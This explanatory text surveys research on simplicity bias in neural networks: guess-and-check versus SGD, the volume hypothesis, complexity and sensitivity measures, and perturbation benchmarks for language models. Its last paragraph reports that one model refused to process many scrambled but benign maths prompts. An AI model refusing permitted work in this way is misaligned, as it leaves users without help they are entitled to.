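An untrained network is already biased towards simple functions, and training adds biases of its own. One is the bias towards small weights, which led the linear model of Puli and colleagues to a shortcut. Researchers disagree about whether the initial bias or the biases of training determine the function a trained network computes. Some argue that training behaves roughly like drawing random weights until a draw fits the data, so the prior P(f) predicts the result. Others argue that training moves the weights far from their starting values, and that its own biases can outweigh the prior.

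### Drawing weights until the data fit

Suppose someone draws random weights again and again, discards every network that gets a training example wrong, and keeps the first one that gets them all right. Researchers call this procedure guess-and-check. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it returns the function f for a training set S:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S).

Here P(S | f) is 1 if f fits every training example and 0 otherwise, and P(S) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit. Functions that don't fit get probability 0, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

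For example, four functions fit the six three-bit inputs on which FIRST and MAJORITY agree. Suppose the prior gave 2% to FIRST, 1% to MAJORITY and 0.5% to each of the other two. P(S) would then be 4%, and guess-and-check would return FIRST half the time and MAJORITY a quarter of the time. FIRST would still be twice as likely as MAJORITY, because guess-and-check preserves the prior's ratio between any two rules that fit the data.

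*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal reason why gradient descent might produce functions in the same proportions as random sampling, even though it starts from a single draw and improves it. Each function has a volume, which is its share of weight space, and a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which training ends at that function. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a function with a far larger volume will probably have a larger basin too. Where volumes are similar, other influences could easily determine which function training reaches.

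### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues tested this with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of training examples. In their main experiment, they trained a million fully connected networks, each with two intermediate layers of 1,024 units, to sort 10,000 handwritten digits into even and odd. They stopped training each network once it labelled every training image correctly. They identified each network's function by its labels for 100 test images, which gives about 10^30 possible functions, and counted how often each one appeared.

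A random network has almost no chance of fitting 10,000 labels, so Mingard and colleagues could not find one by guess-and-check. They instead used a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The outputs of such a network on any set of images follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and standard formulas update that distribution to account for the training labels. The researchers drew a million sets of test labels from the updated distribution.

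The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample. A common function's probability under training was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under random drawing, although the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for random draws.

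Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on images of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews and a small network on measurements of the ionosphere. The match was looser when the loss function required a further approximation, and closer with more training data. Changing the training algorithm made only a small difference.

The agreement is less surprising than it looks. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole set of labels is roughly the product of the probabilities for the individual images. The agreement therefore arises mostly because trained and random networks tend to misclassify the same images, with similar probabilities. Two quite different learners could agree in this way if both were accurate.

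### Where the match broke down

Randomising 20% of the training labels made the match much worse. Trained networks got 13.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 5.8% for the random draws. The functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The argument about basins predicts this, because noisy labels reduce the differences in probability between accurate and inaccurate functions.

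Training settings that have no effect on the prior also changed the results. With Adam, the average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512, and a higher learning rate reversed part of the increase. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, and they are tiny compared with the range of probabilities, which spans hundreds of orders of magnitude, but the larger batches still more than doubled the number of mistakes.

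The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent with tiny steps in an infinitely wide network. It was worse at predicting what SGD would find than the Gaussian process, even though the Gaussian process does not model training. It missed functions that about a third of the trained networks had learned. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the tiny steps may be responsible.

### Do good solutions fill more of weight space?

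Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the related volume hypothesis in 2022, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new inputs fill far more of the weight space than those that do badly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that this hypothesis makes much the same predictions as the claim that SGD approximates Bayesian sampling.

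Buzaglo and colleagues use a counting argument to show why guess-and-check can generalise. If a random draw computes the intended rule with probability p, the search needs about 1/p draws on average to reach that rule, though it may stop earlier at another function that fits the training data. It therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p functions, so the earlier guarantee for a learner that chooses from a limited list applies, with H about 1/p.

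A network with 40 intermediate units, whose weights are each −1, 0 or 1, computes FIRST on 100 bits if 140 of its weights have particular values, so p is at least 3^−140. About 1,600 examples then guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, although there are 2^100 possible inputs. With 1,000 units, 1,100 weights need particular values, and the same guarantee requires about 12,000 examples.

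In matrix factorization, a simplified setting where the model is a product of matrices, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider. A weaker guarantee alone would not establish this. The paper also proves that guess-and-check can generalise worse than gradient descent in this setting. It generalises better as the number of matrices grows.

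Earlier experiments on the volume hypothesis also conflicted, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). Peleg and Hein ran guess-and-check with up to 32 training examples and got worse results than with SGD. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics on larger datasets and found that typical solutions often did as well as SGD's or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflicting results.

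They tested three convolutional networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1, on datasets of 30, 300 and 600 images. To count the weight settings that guess-and-check could return, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Whenever the walk visits a combination of training and test accuracy, the algorithm adds a penalty that makes returning to it less likely. Eventually the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, and the accumulated penalties show how many weight settings each one has. Among settings with perfect training accuracy, one narrow range of test accuracy was by far the most common.

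The table compares that typical accuracy with the accuracy of gradient descent for the simplest of the three networks. Full gradient descent uses all the training images at every step.

| Training images | Typical random solution | Full gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 digits | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 digits | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 digits | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| 30 clothing images | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
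| 300 clothing images | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| 600 clothing images | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of training matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. In all three networks, full gradient descent was ahead by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 points with 600.

The gap had not closed by 600 images, however, and most of the narrowing came between 30 and 300. From 300 to 600, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six comparisons. The gap narrowed partly because every method improved. On digits, the typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Mingard and colleagues found a close match with 10,000 images, which is consistent with the methods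 converging, but their result relies on the infinite-width approximation. Wider networks did better under random sampling in five of six comparisons, so the theorem about matrix factorization may not apply to networks like these.

### How long a network remembers its starting weights

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* tests whether the scale of a network's initial random weights still affects its test accuracy after training. The researchers trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 at 25 initial scales from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten runs at each scale, and kept the training method fixed within each comparison. A remaining effect would mean that training had not fully erased the influence of the initialization.

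| Training method, with batches of 128 images | Gap in test accuracy between best and worst initial scale |
|---|---|
| SGD, small steps, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 points |
| SGD, small steps, 5,000 passes | about 26 points |
| SGD, steps ten times larger | 23.8 points |
| SGD, steps ten times larger, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Adam, small steps | 4.3 points |
| Standard tuned recipe for SGD | 0.0 points |

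With small steps, SGD fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The standard recipe, which combines large steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, reached 94.2% at every scale.

Training can fit the data exactly and still leave the final weights dependent on the initial ones, as in a network with two weights. Let its output be a × b × x, and let the correct value of a × b be 1. When gradient descent takes tiny steps, a changes at a rate proportional to b, and b changes at a rate proportional to a, with the same factor in both. The value of a² − b² therefore never changes. If the weights start positive with a² − b² = 0, they end at a = b = 1. If they start positive with a² − b² = 3.75, they end at a = 2 and b = ½. Both networks are perfectly accurate, and further training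 won't bring their weights closer together.

Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the difference in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times their size. The influence of the initialization fades once λt is well above 1, however many passes through the data that takes. In the image experiments, a λt of 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, while 4.7 left less than one point. The randomness of SGD also removes this influence, but extremely slowly when the steps are small. Its estimated total effect, the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size, was only 0.012 after 5,000 passes.

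The experiment doesn't fully support the study's conclusion that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from effects that accumulate during training, rather than from the parameter-function map at initialization. The networks use batch normalization, which rescales their internal signals to a standard size, so multiplying the initial weights by a constant has little effect on which function an untrained network computes. It mainly changes how far a step of a given size moves that function. The experiment therefore probably varied the effective step size more than it varied P(f). In the earlier experiment with tanh networks, a larger weight spread did make untrained networks compute more complex functions, and the difference survived training.

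Forgetting is also compatible with the random-draw account. In guess-and-check, the draw that is kept is independent of the draws that were discarded. And weight decay favours small weights, as a bell-curve prior does, so it can replace the initial distribution with another one. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) proposes a theory that combines elements of both views. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach. Under reasonable settings, if SGD settles into a steady distribution locally, that distribution is a Bayesian one adjusted for which weights are accessible.

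### Circular arguments and overstated claims

The random-draw account needs evidence for a prior that favours simple functions, and that evidence can't come only from trained networks. If we inferred the prior from the simplicity of trained networks, by assuming that training resembles random drawing, we could not then use it to explain that simplicity. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring the prior without any training, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did.

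This objection applies more strongly to the volume hypothesis. Saying that networks generalise because good solutions fill most of the space is close to saying that a typical solution is good. Pakman and colleagues call volume, as a basic explanation, "either tautological or ill-defined". They treat large volumes as a consequence of simplicity bias, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as on the network. A full explanation also needs the claim that real data follow simple rules.

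People have also claimed more than the results show. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online summary, said that functions with low Kolmogorov complexity fill larger volumes. A commenter called this wording "extremely misleading", because the measure used in the experiments detects only some ways of compressing a function. Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here, but said he had used the term because of the theoretical bound, which seems to describe the results for several measures quite well. The summary also warns that the experiments covered only small tasks, because they required retraining networks hundreds of thousands of times.

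Other critics doubt that a Gaussian process can stand in for a trained network, because it can't develop new internal features, such as a unit that responds to cars. Defenders reply that it is used only to estimate volumes, and that random drawing gives the same probabilities whether or not the early layers develop useful features. Even so, the features that develop during gradient descent could still affect which function it finds. One reason to suspect they do is that transformers learn FIRST well even though the weight settings that compute it at every length have zero volume.

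The experiments of Mingard and colleagues also provide little evidence about shortcuts. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its labels on test images from the same source as the training images, so an intended rule and a shortcut that agree on those images count as the same function. Even a perfect match between training and random drawing would therefore not show that both produce the rule and the shortcut in the same proportions.

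### Separating the two accounts

A decisive experiment would change the prior while keeping the training method fixed, then change the training method while keeping the prior fixed. The weight-spread experiment did the first, but changing the spread also changes where training starts, so both accounts predict some effect. Real random draws would be a more precise test, because they give exact proportions to compare with those of trained networks.

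Such draws are practical for very small problems. If the training set is the six inputs on which FIRST and MAJORITY agree, about one draw in 64 would fit the labels even under an unbiased prior. Researchers could count how often guess-and-check returns each of the four functions that fit, for several spreads of the initial weights, and compare the counts with those from SGD, Adam and training with weight decay. If the random-draw account is right, the ratio of FIRST to MAJORITY should follow the prior and stay nearly the same under every training method. The ratio should instead depend mainly on the method if training has a strong bias of its own.

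## Do the measures agree on what is simple?

The preferences for low Lempel-Ziv complexity, low frequency and low sensitivity often coincide but are not the same. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* says that the notions of simplicity in this literature are not equivalent. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) calls spectral bias "a related but different effect", because it concerns what a network learns early in training.

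### Four functions on ten bits

The measures can disagree even on functions of ten bits, which have only 1,024 possible inputs. FIRST, MAJORITY and PARITY all have short programs. If x is the list of bits, they can be written in Python as `x[0]`, `sum(x)>5` and `sum(x)%2`. At eight bits per character, none takes more than 64 bits.

A function that returns 1 on 51 of the 1,024 inputs, chosen at random (about 5%), and 0 on the rest is unlikely to have a short program. There are about 2^288 such functions, so nearly all of them need roughly 290 bits in any language chosen beforehand. But their average sensitivity is very low. Flipping a bit changes the output only when exactly one of the two inputs, before and after the flip, is among the 51, which has a probability of about 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. With ten bits to flip, the average sensitivity is about 0.95.

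| Function on 10 bits | Program length | Degree | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 32 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | 64 bits | 10 | 2.46 | 6 |
| PARITY | 64 bits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 on 51 random inputs | about 290 bits | 10 | about 0.95 | 10 |

The random function has by far the longest program and the lowest average sensitivity. PARITY has a short program and the highest average sensitivity possible. Degree can't tell PARITY, MAJORITY and the random function apart. (The random function has degree 10 because the coefficient of the product of all ten bits is zero only if a function returns 1 equally often on inputs with an even and an odd number of 1s, and 51 doesn't divide in half.)

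The random function has low average sensitivity because it is nearly constant. About 81% of its Fourier-Walsh weight is at degree 0. The other 19% has a mean degree of 5, the same as for a truth table filled in by coin tosses. A network with a spectral bias should therefore quickly learn to answer 0 and more slowly learn the 51 exceptions.

The measures also disagree about functions that are far from constant. Reversing FIRST's output on 51 random inputs gives a function that still returns 1 on about half of all inputs but takes about 290 more bits to describe than FIRST. Its average sensitivity is about 1.76, lower than MAJORITY's. The disagreement grows with input length. On 20 bits, a function that returns 1 on a random 2.5% of inputs still has an average sensitivity below 1, but it takes about 177,000 bits to describe.

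Evidence that a network favours low sensitivity is not evidence that it favours short programs. For example, Bhattamishra and colleagues found PARITY far more often among random LSTMs than among random transformers. The program for PARITY is equally short in both cases, so program length can't explain the difference.

An intended rule can also be simple by one measure but not by another. Many communication systems add a parity bit to each message to detect errors. The rule for computing it takes one line, but changing any one bit of the message changes the result. A list of 51 recalled products among 1,024 product codes is the opposite. Its average sensitivity is low, but no short rule produces it. A preference for low sensitivity doesn't help much here either, because it would make a network answer "not recalled" for codes it had never seen. The network would be right about 95% of the time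 but wrong on every recalled product missing from the training data.

### What low sensitivity does guarantee

Bhattamishra and colleagues write that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity. This is true of maximum sensitivity but not of average sensitivity. If no input has a sensitivity above k, the function's outputs on all inputs within 2k bit flips of some starting input determine the rest of its truth table. For k = 1 and ten-bit inputs, that is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 inputs, so a program needs only 56 stored bits and a fixed procedure for filling in the rest. For 100-bit inputs, it needs 5,051 stored bits, although the truth table has 2^100 entries.

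The guarantee weakens quickly as k rises. On ten bits it requires 386 stored bits for k = 2 and the whole table for k = 5. It doesn't help with the random function above, because about 30 of that function's 51 chosen inputs have sensitivity 10, since all ten of their neighbours return 0. The experiments on transformers mostly measured average sensitivity, which can be low even when some inputs are this sensitive.

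Low average sensitivity guarantees only that the function is close to a simpler one. Because average sensitivity is the mean degree, the share of weight at degree k or above can't exceed the average sensitivity divided by k. Bhattamishra and colleagues also cite Ehud Friedgut's theorem that a function of only a few bits can approximate any function of low average sensitivity. For example, the constant function 0 agrees with the random function on 95% of inputs. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the exceptions matter. PARITY has no such approximation, since every function of lower degree agrees with it on exactly half of the inputs.

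### Why the measures seem to agree

Experiments have found much more agreement than these examples suggest. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five measures on the functions computed by their random seven-input networks and found that the measures correlated. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared measures on 200,000 random transformers and LSTMs. They found that sensitivity correlated with entropy, with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and with the critical sample ratio (the share of inputs where at least one flip changes the output). Mingard and colleagues took such results to mean that their own findings should not depend much on the choice of measure.

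This agreement partly reflects the many nearly constant functions in the samples, which score low on almost any measure. The correlations are much less informative about a particular function that someone wants a network to learn. For instance, FIRST is as complex as a function can be by the critical sample ratio, because every input has a bit that changes the output when flipped, as with PARITY. The ratio is 45% for MAJORITY and about 43% for the random function.

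Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no comparison of complexity measures on popular image datasets. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier studies used sensitivity in place of complexity. It proposes calling a function complex if its highest-order derivative is large relative to the others. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fits polynomials to a network's output along paths between data points and measures complexity by their degree. Like sensitivity, both measures can disagree with program length. For example, a sine wave has a very short formula, but it has non-zero derivatives of every order, and only a high-degree polynomial can approximate it over many cycles.

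### What Lempel-Ziv complexity misses

Valle Pérez and colleagues judged that the order in which the inputs are listed hardly matters, as long as that order is simple. This is true of Kolmogorov complexity, which changes by at most the length of a short program that rearranges the rows. It is not always true of the Lempel-Ziv score, at least on small tables.

A Gray code, for example, is a simple order in which each input differs from the previous one in a single bit: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. In this order, the table of PARITY becomes 01010101, which splits into three words instead of five. Its score falls from 15 to 9, so PARITY goes from being the most complex of the three functions to being tied with FIRST as the simplest. MAJORITY stays at 12.

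On seven bits, the size used in the main experiments, PARITY scores 91 when the inputs are listed in numerical order and 21 when they are listed in Gray-code order. In one test by Mingard and colleagues, networks with the smallest spread of weights learned only functions that scored about 70 or less. PARITY would fall inside or outside that range depending on the order of the inputs.

The score also depends on the order of the input bits. For functions of ten bits, with the inputs listed in numerical order, a function that copies the first or last bit scores 30, and one that copies any other bit scores 40. All ten functions have an average sensitivity of 1.

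Lempel-Ziv complexity can also give its highest scores to functions that aren't random. Valle Pérez and colleagues took their target functions from random networks, and trained networks did well even on some targets with the maximum score. They suggest that the networks' bias reflects a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel-Ziv. But since the targets came from the same kind of network, they may be simple only in the sense that such a network computes them easily.

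The most serious limit for harder inputs is that a truth table covers only one input length. On seven bits, the parity of all the bits and the parity of the first seven have the same table and therefore the same Lempel-Ziv score. On eight bits, they disagree on half of the inputs. Programs written for every length do distinguish the two rules, since `sum(x)%2` is four characters shorter than `sum(x[:7])%2`. The Lempel-Ziv score also changes with input length. FIRST scores 21 on seven bits and 30 on ten, although its program is the same.

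### Small weights and short programs

A recent theorem connects program length to something that training does influence, the size of the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks whose weights are all multiples of some small number δ. For any such network, one can add up the squares of the weights, which is the quantity that weight decay pushes down, and divide by δ². Let N(f) be the smallest total among all the networks that compute f. Musat proves that

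N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The proof works in both directions.

1. *From a network to a program.* Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the total, so there are at most N of them. Once the unused units are gone, about log₂ N bits are enough to state where each non-zero weight belongs. A program can therefore describe and run the network using about N log₂ N bits.
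2. *From a program to a network.* A large grid of weights, most of them zero, stores the program in the positions of its non-zero entries. A small circuit reads the grid one cell at a time, and a fixed set of further weights runs the program. Each position can carry about log₂ K bits, so a program of K bits needs about K / log₂ K non-zero weights.

The theorem covers transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly until they halt, with a memory that grows at every step. Such a network can run any program, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't do. The theorem assumes that the weights have fixed precision and a maximum size, that all other values are computed exactly, and that the network can be as large as necessary. For ordinary networks, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a related result by Jacot,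 which links a measure of weight size to the size of the smallest circuit that computes a function, rather than to the length of its shortest program.

The approximation also improves very slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but Musat's construction uses about 375,000 for the grid alone. The grid's count comes within a factor of two of the formula's figure only when the program reaches about 2^44 bits, or two terabytes.

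Above all, the theorem concerns the smallest weights that could compute a function, and training may not find them. Musat says the result does not cover how training proceeds. Gradient descent can settle on a network that no small change improves, even if a very different network has much smaller weights. No training method could always find the minimum, because a program could then use N(f) to estimate K(f) closely enough to contradict the proof that no program can compute K(f).

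The link between small weights and short programs doesn't carry over easily to random networks either. Musat examines larger and larger networks whose weights are drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small total almost never occur. If that number stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output.

A prior that fell exponentially with N(f) would also have probabilities that add up to infinity. About 2^K functions have complexity K, and the prior would reduce the probability of each only by a factor exponential in K / log₂ K, which is too little to offset their number. The theorem therefore gives a reason why weight decay might favour short programs, but it doesn't support the Oxford group's claim about the parameter-function map. Musat leaves open whether some other distribution of weights would do better.

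### Can any preference count as simplicity?

Program length depends on the language, so some critics conclude that the claim of a simplicity bias is empty. Sterkenburg points out that every method of prediction favours short descriptions in some language. Such a language gives each function with probability P a code about log₂(1/P) bits long, so the most probable functions have the shortest codes, whatever they are.

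Random networks can supply such a language. The five-bit PARITY function had a probability of about 1 in 30,000 among random LSTMs, so its code in their language is 15 bits long. It did not appear among 10 million random transformers, which suggests that its code in their language is at least 21 bits long. Each design favours functions that are simple in its own language by definition, whatever the experiment found.

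Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where sums wrap around after 18 as on a clock. A learner is told that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits and gives f(0) = 9. Whether the second rule is more complicated depends on the language used to write it. The learner could consider only straight lines, a₁x + a₀, of which there are 361. But there are also exactly 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and they are just as short in a language with a single symbol for x³ − 4x². Low degree is not a reliable guide to simplicity either, because rounding down to a multiple of ten is a simple rule that low-degree polynomials fit very badly.

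The usual defence is that switching languages changes K by at most a constant. Sterkenburg replies that this helps only if the two languages are fixed first, because for any given sequence one can choose two languages whose values of K differ by any amount. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that it is useful, "or even meaningful", to treat the prior that Mingard and colleagues measured as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg still finds the measurement interesting as a starting point for asking which data the bias suits.

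Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any prior can count as a simplicity bias, and propose accessibility instead. They measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it, where the program can use all the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command retrieves it on a computer with internet access. The learner's situation then determines the choice of language, but not which functions a particular network favours. Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs.

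The objection defeats the claim that networks favour functions that are simple in some language or other, because no observation could count against that claim, but it doesn't defeat a claim whose measure of simplicity was chosen in advance. Lempel and Ziv published their method in 1976, and researchers were studying sensitivity by the 1980s, long before anyone applied either measure to random networks. The networks could have shown no bias towards simplicity on these measures, and the bias did weaken when Mingard and colleagues increased the spread of the weights.

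PARITY allows a sharper test because the measures disagree on it. It has twice the average sensitivity of a typical random function but a much shorter program. Random networks should therefore compute it less often than the average function if they favour only low sensitivity, and more often if they favour short programs. Random LSTMs computed five-bit PARITY about 140,000 times as often as the average function. This counts against a pure preference for low sensitivity and fits a preference for short programs, or at least for rules that need only a small memory. For transformers, 10 million draws were too few for this test.

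## Does sensitivity predict which problems are hard?

If transformers favour functions of low sensitivity, they should have most trouble with problems where small changes to the input easily change the answer. Researchers have looked for this pattern in language tasks, but they use "sensitivity" for different quantities. The following problem can illustrate the differences: "Ana has 12 apples. She eats 5 and buys 3 more. How many apples does she have now?"

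- *Task sensitivity* is how easily changes to the problem alter the correct answer. Replacing 5 with 6 changes it from 10 to 9.
- *Model sensitivity* is how easily changes to the problem alter the answer a model gives, rightly or wrongly.
- *Instability* is how often a model's answer changes when the correct answer stays the same, for example when Ana becomes Eva or someone mistypes "apples".

A perfect model is exactly as sensitive as the task and has no instability. A model that answers 10 to everything also has no instability, so low instability is not evidence of skill. The bias that researchers have measured in transformers is about model sensitivity, but the claim that sensitive problems are hard is about task sensitivity.

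### Block sensitivity in language tasks

The claim for language goes back to *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021). Flipping one bit has no direct equivalent in a sentence, because words depend on each other. If we replace one adjective in the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" with a negative one, we get a sentence that hardly anyone would write. Replacing all three gives an ordinary negative review. Hahn and colleagues therefore used block sensitivity. For a function of bits, this is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits in an input such that flipping all the bits in any one group changes the output.

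Their version for language also takes into account how likely each change is. They estimated it in four steps.

1. Pick a group of words and have a gap-filling language model (XLNet or u-PMLM) write ten replacements that suit the rest of the text.
2. Label the ten new texts from −1 to +1 with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer from 2019, after further training on the task. Its labels stand in for the correct ones.
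3. Take the variance of the ten labels, which is 0 if they all agree and 1 if half are −1 and half are +1.
4. Divide the text into non-overlapping groups in the way that makes the sum of the variances largest. This sum is the block sensitivity.

The review above scores 0.93 and has only one group of words that can flip the label. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" has three such groups and scores 1.88. Entailment problems, which ask whether a passage implies a statement, can have more. In one, the passage says Steve Jobs resigned from Apple and the statement says he worked there. The models found five separate parts where a change, such as replacing Apple with Google in the statement, could break the implication.

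Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 tasks and found that it predicted which were hard for two simpler models but not for RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. Tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews scored low, mostly below three. The highest averages came from tests of entailment, paraphrase and pronoun reference, which their designers meant to require reasoning. The correlation between a task's average sensitivity and a model's improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71 for a simple model that averages word representations, −0.82 for an LSTM and −0.05 for RoBERTa.

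For the averaging model, part of the reason is mathematical. If a model averages features that each depend on k adjacent words, its block sensitivity can't exceed

2 × L² × C² × k²,

where C is the maximum size of a feature and L is how steeply the output responds to the average. The length of the text doesn't matter. LSTMs have no such limit, but they too found sensitive functions hard. When Hahn and colleagues trained them on random functions of 7 to 15 bits, they quickly fitted those with low sensitivity. On highly sensitive ones they did little better than chance, even after 100,000 steps.

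Sensitivity also predicted which individual film reviews the models got wrong, but sentence length did not. This held even for RoBERTa, although it handled sensitive reviews better than the simpler models. Sensitive reviews tended to mix praise with criticism, so some may be hard because they are ambiguous. RoBERTa also supplied the labels used to estimate sensitivity, so its uncertainty could have inflated the estimates. To check this, the researchers had people label the altered texts. Estimates based on the human labels correlated with the original ones at 0.85 for reviews and 0.91 for entailment, and entailment remained the more sensitive task.

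They also used the LSTM instead of RoBERTa to supply the labels. On entailment, where the LSTM did no better than guessing, the estimate was about 0.5 for every text. A weak model can have low sensitivity just because it hasn't learned the task, so the model's sensitivity is a poor guide to the task's sensitivity.

Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a model sensitive operations that many tasks share, so each new task requires only a simple function on top of them. This would explain why the correlation across tasks disappeared for RoBERTa, a very old model by current standards.

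### Counting the words that matter

At least six words in the apple problem can each change the answer on their own:

| Change | New answer (originally 10) |
|---|---|
| 12 to 13 | 11 |
| eats to picks | 20 |
| 5 to 6 | 9 |
| buys to sells | 4 |
| 3 to 4 | 11 |
| more to pears | 7 |

In the review of the gorgeous, witty movie, no adjective matters this much, because the other two are also positive. The difference grows with length, since each further event in Ana's day adds a verb and a number that both affect the total, whereas another compliment makes a positive review harder to turn negative. Hahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data, where sensitivity levelled off as the text got longer in simple text classification but kept rising in the more demanding tasks.

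Hahn and colleagues' formula can understate how much a word matters when the answer is a number, though. If ten replacements for "5" give ten different totals, each total occurs only once, and their rule for tasks with several labels gives a variance of 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 instead of 1. A plain count of decisive words is a better guide here.

A high sensitivity count doesn't make a problem hard for everyone, since a child can solve this one. Hahn and colleagues also point out that some functions of low sensitivity are impossible for any program to compute.

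### Small edits that change the answer

Editing problems slightly is one way to test whether models respond correctly to changes. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. The students wrote two versions of each problem, one with a simple edit that changed the answer but not the method, and one with a hard edit that made the original method stop working.

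In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three are picked in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle must then be picked second, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 10 of 20 attempts, sometimes because it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one.

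| Model | Original problems | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Both kinds of edit changed the correct answer. The two strongest models in the table handled the simple edits almost perfectly, but lost 14 to 16 points when the edit required a different method. So a change in the answer is not enough to cause a large drop in score.

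The hard edits also made the mathematics harder, which accounts for some of the loss. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 8 of o1-mini's and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, such as applying the old method without checking that it still worked. In these cases the model was less sensitive to the edit than the task required. We would expect such errors from a bias towards low sensitivity, but also from familiarity with the original problems, which are widely available.

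These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested newer ones on predicting what short programs return. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 99.1% right on the original inputs. On altered inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 19.5 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by about a quarter of a point. Both models took the same test, so the task's sensitivity can't explain the difference between them.

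### Edits that should change nothing

Other tests change the input but keep the correct answer the same, so they measure instability. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an early example in which a model solved a puzzle about two people's ages but failed once someone added an irrelevant sentence about one person's father.

Layout alone can also affect accuracy. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), rearranging the text of mathematics problems reduced accuracy by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by much more for open-weight models. Some layouts had a much larger effect than these averages. On one set of competition problems, Gemini scored 99% with a winding horizontal layout and 65% with the vertical version. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on average, but largely because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts, so its figure is weak evidence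 about its reasoning.

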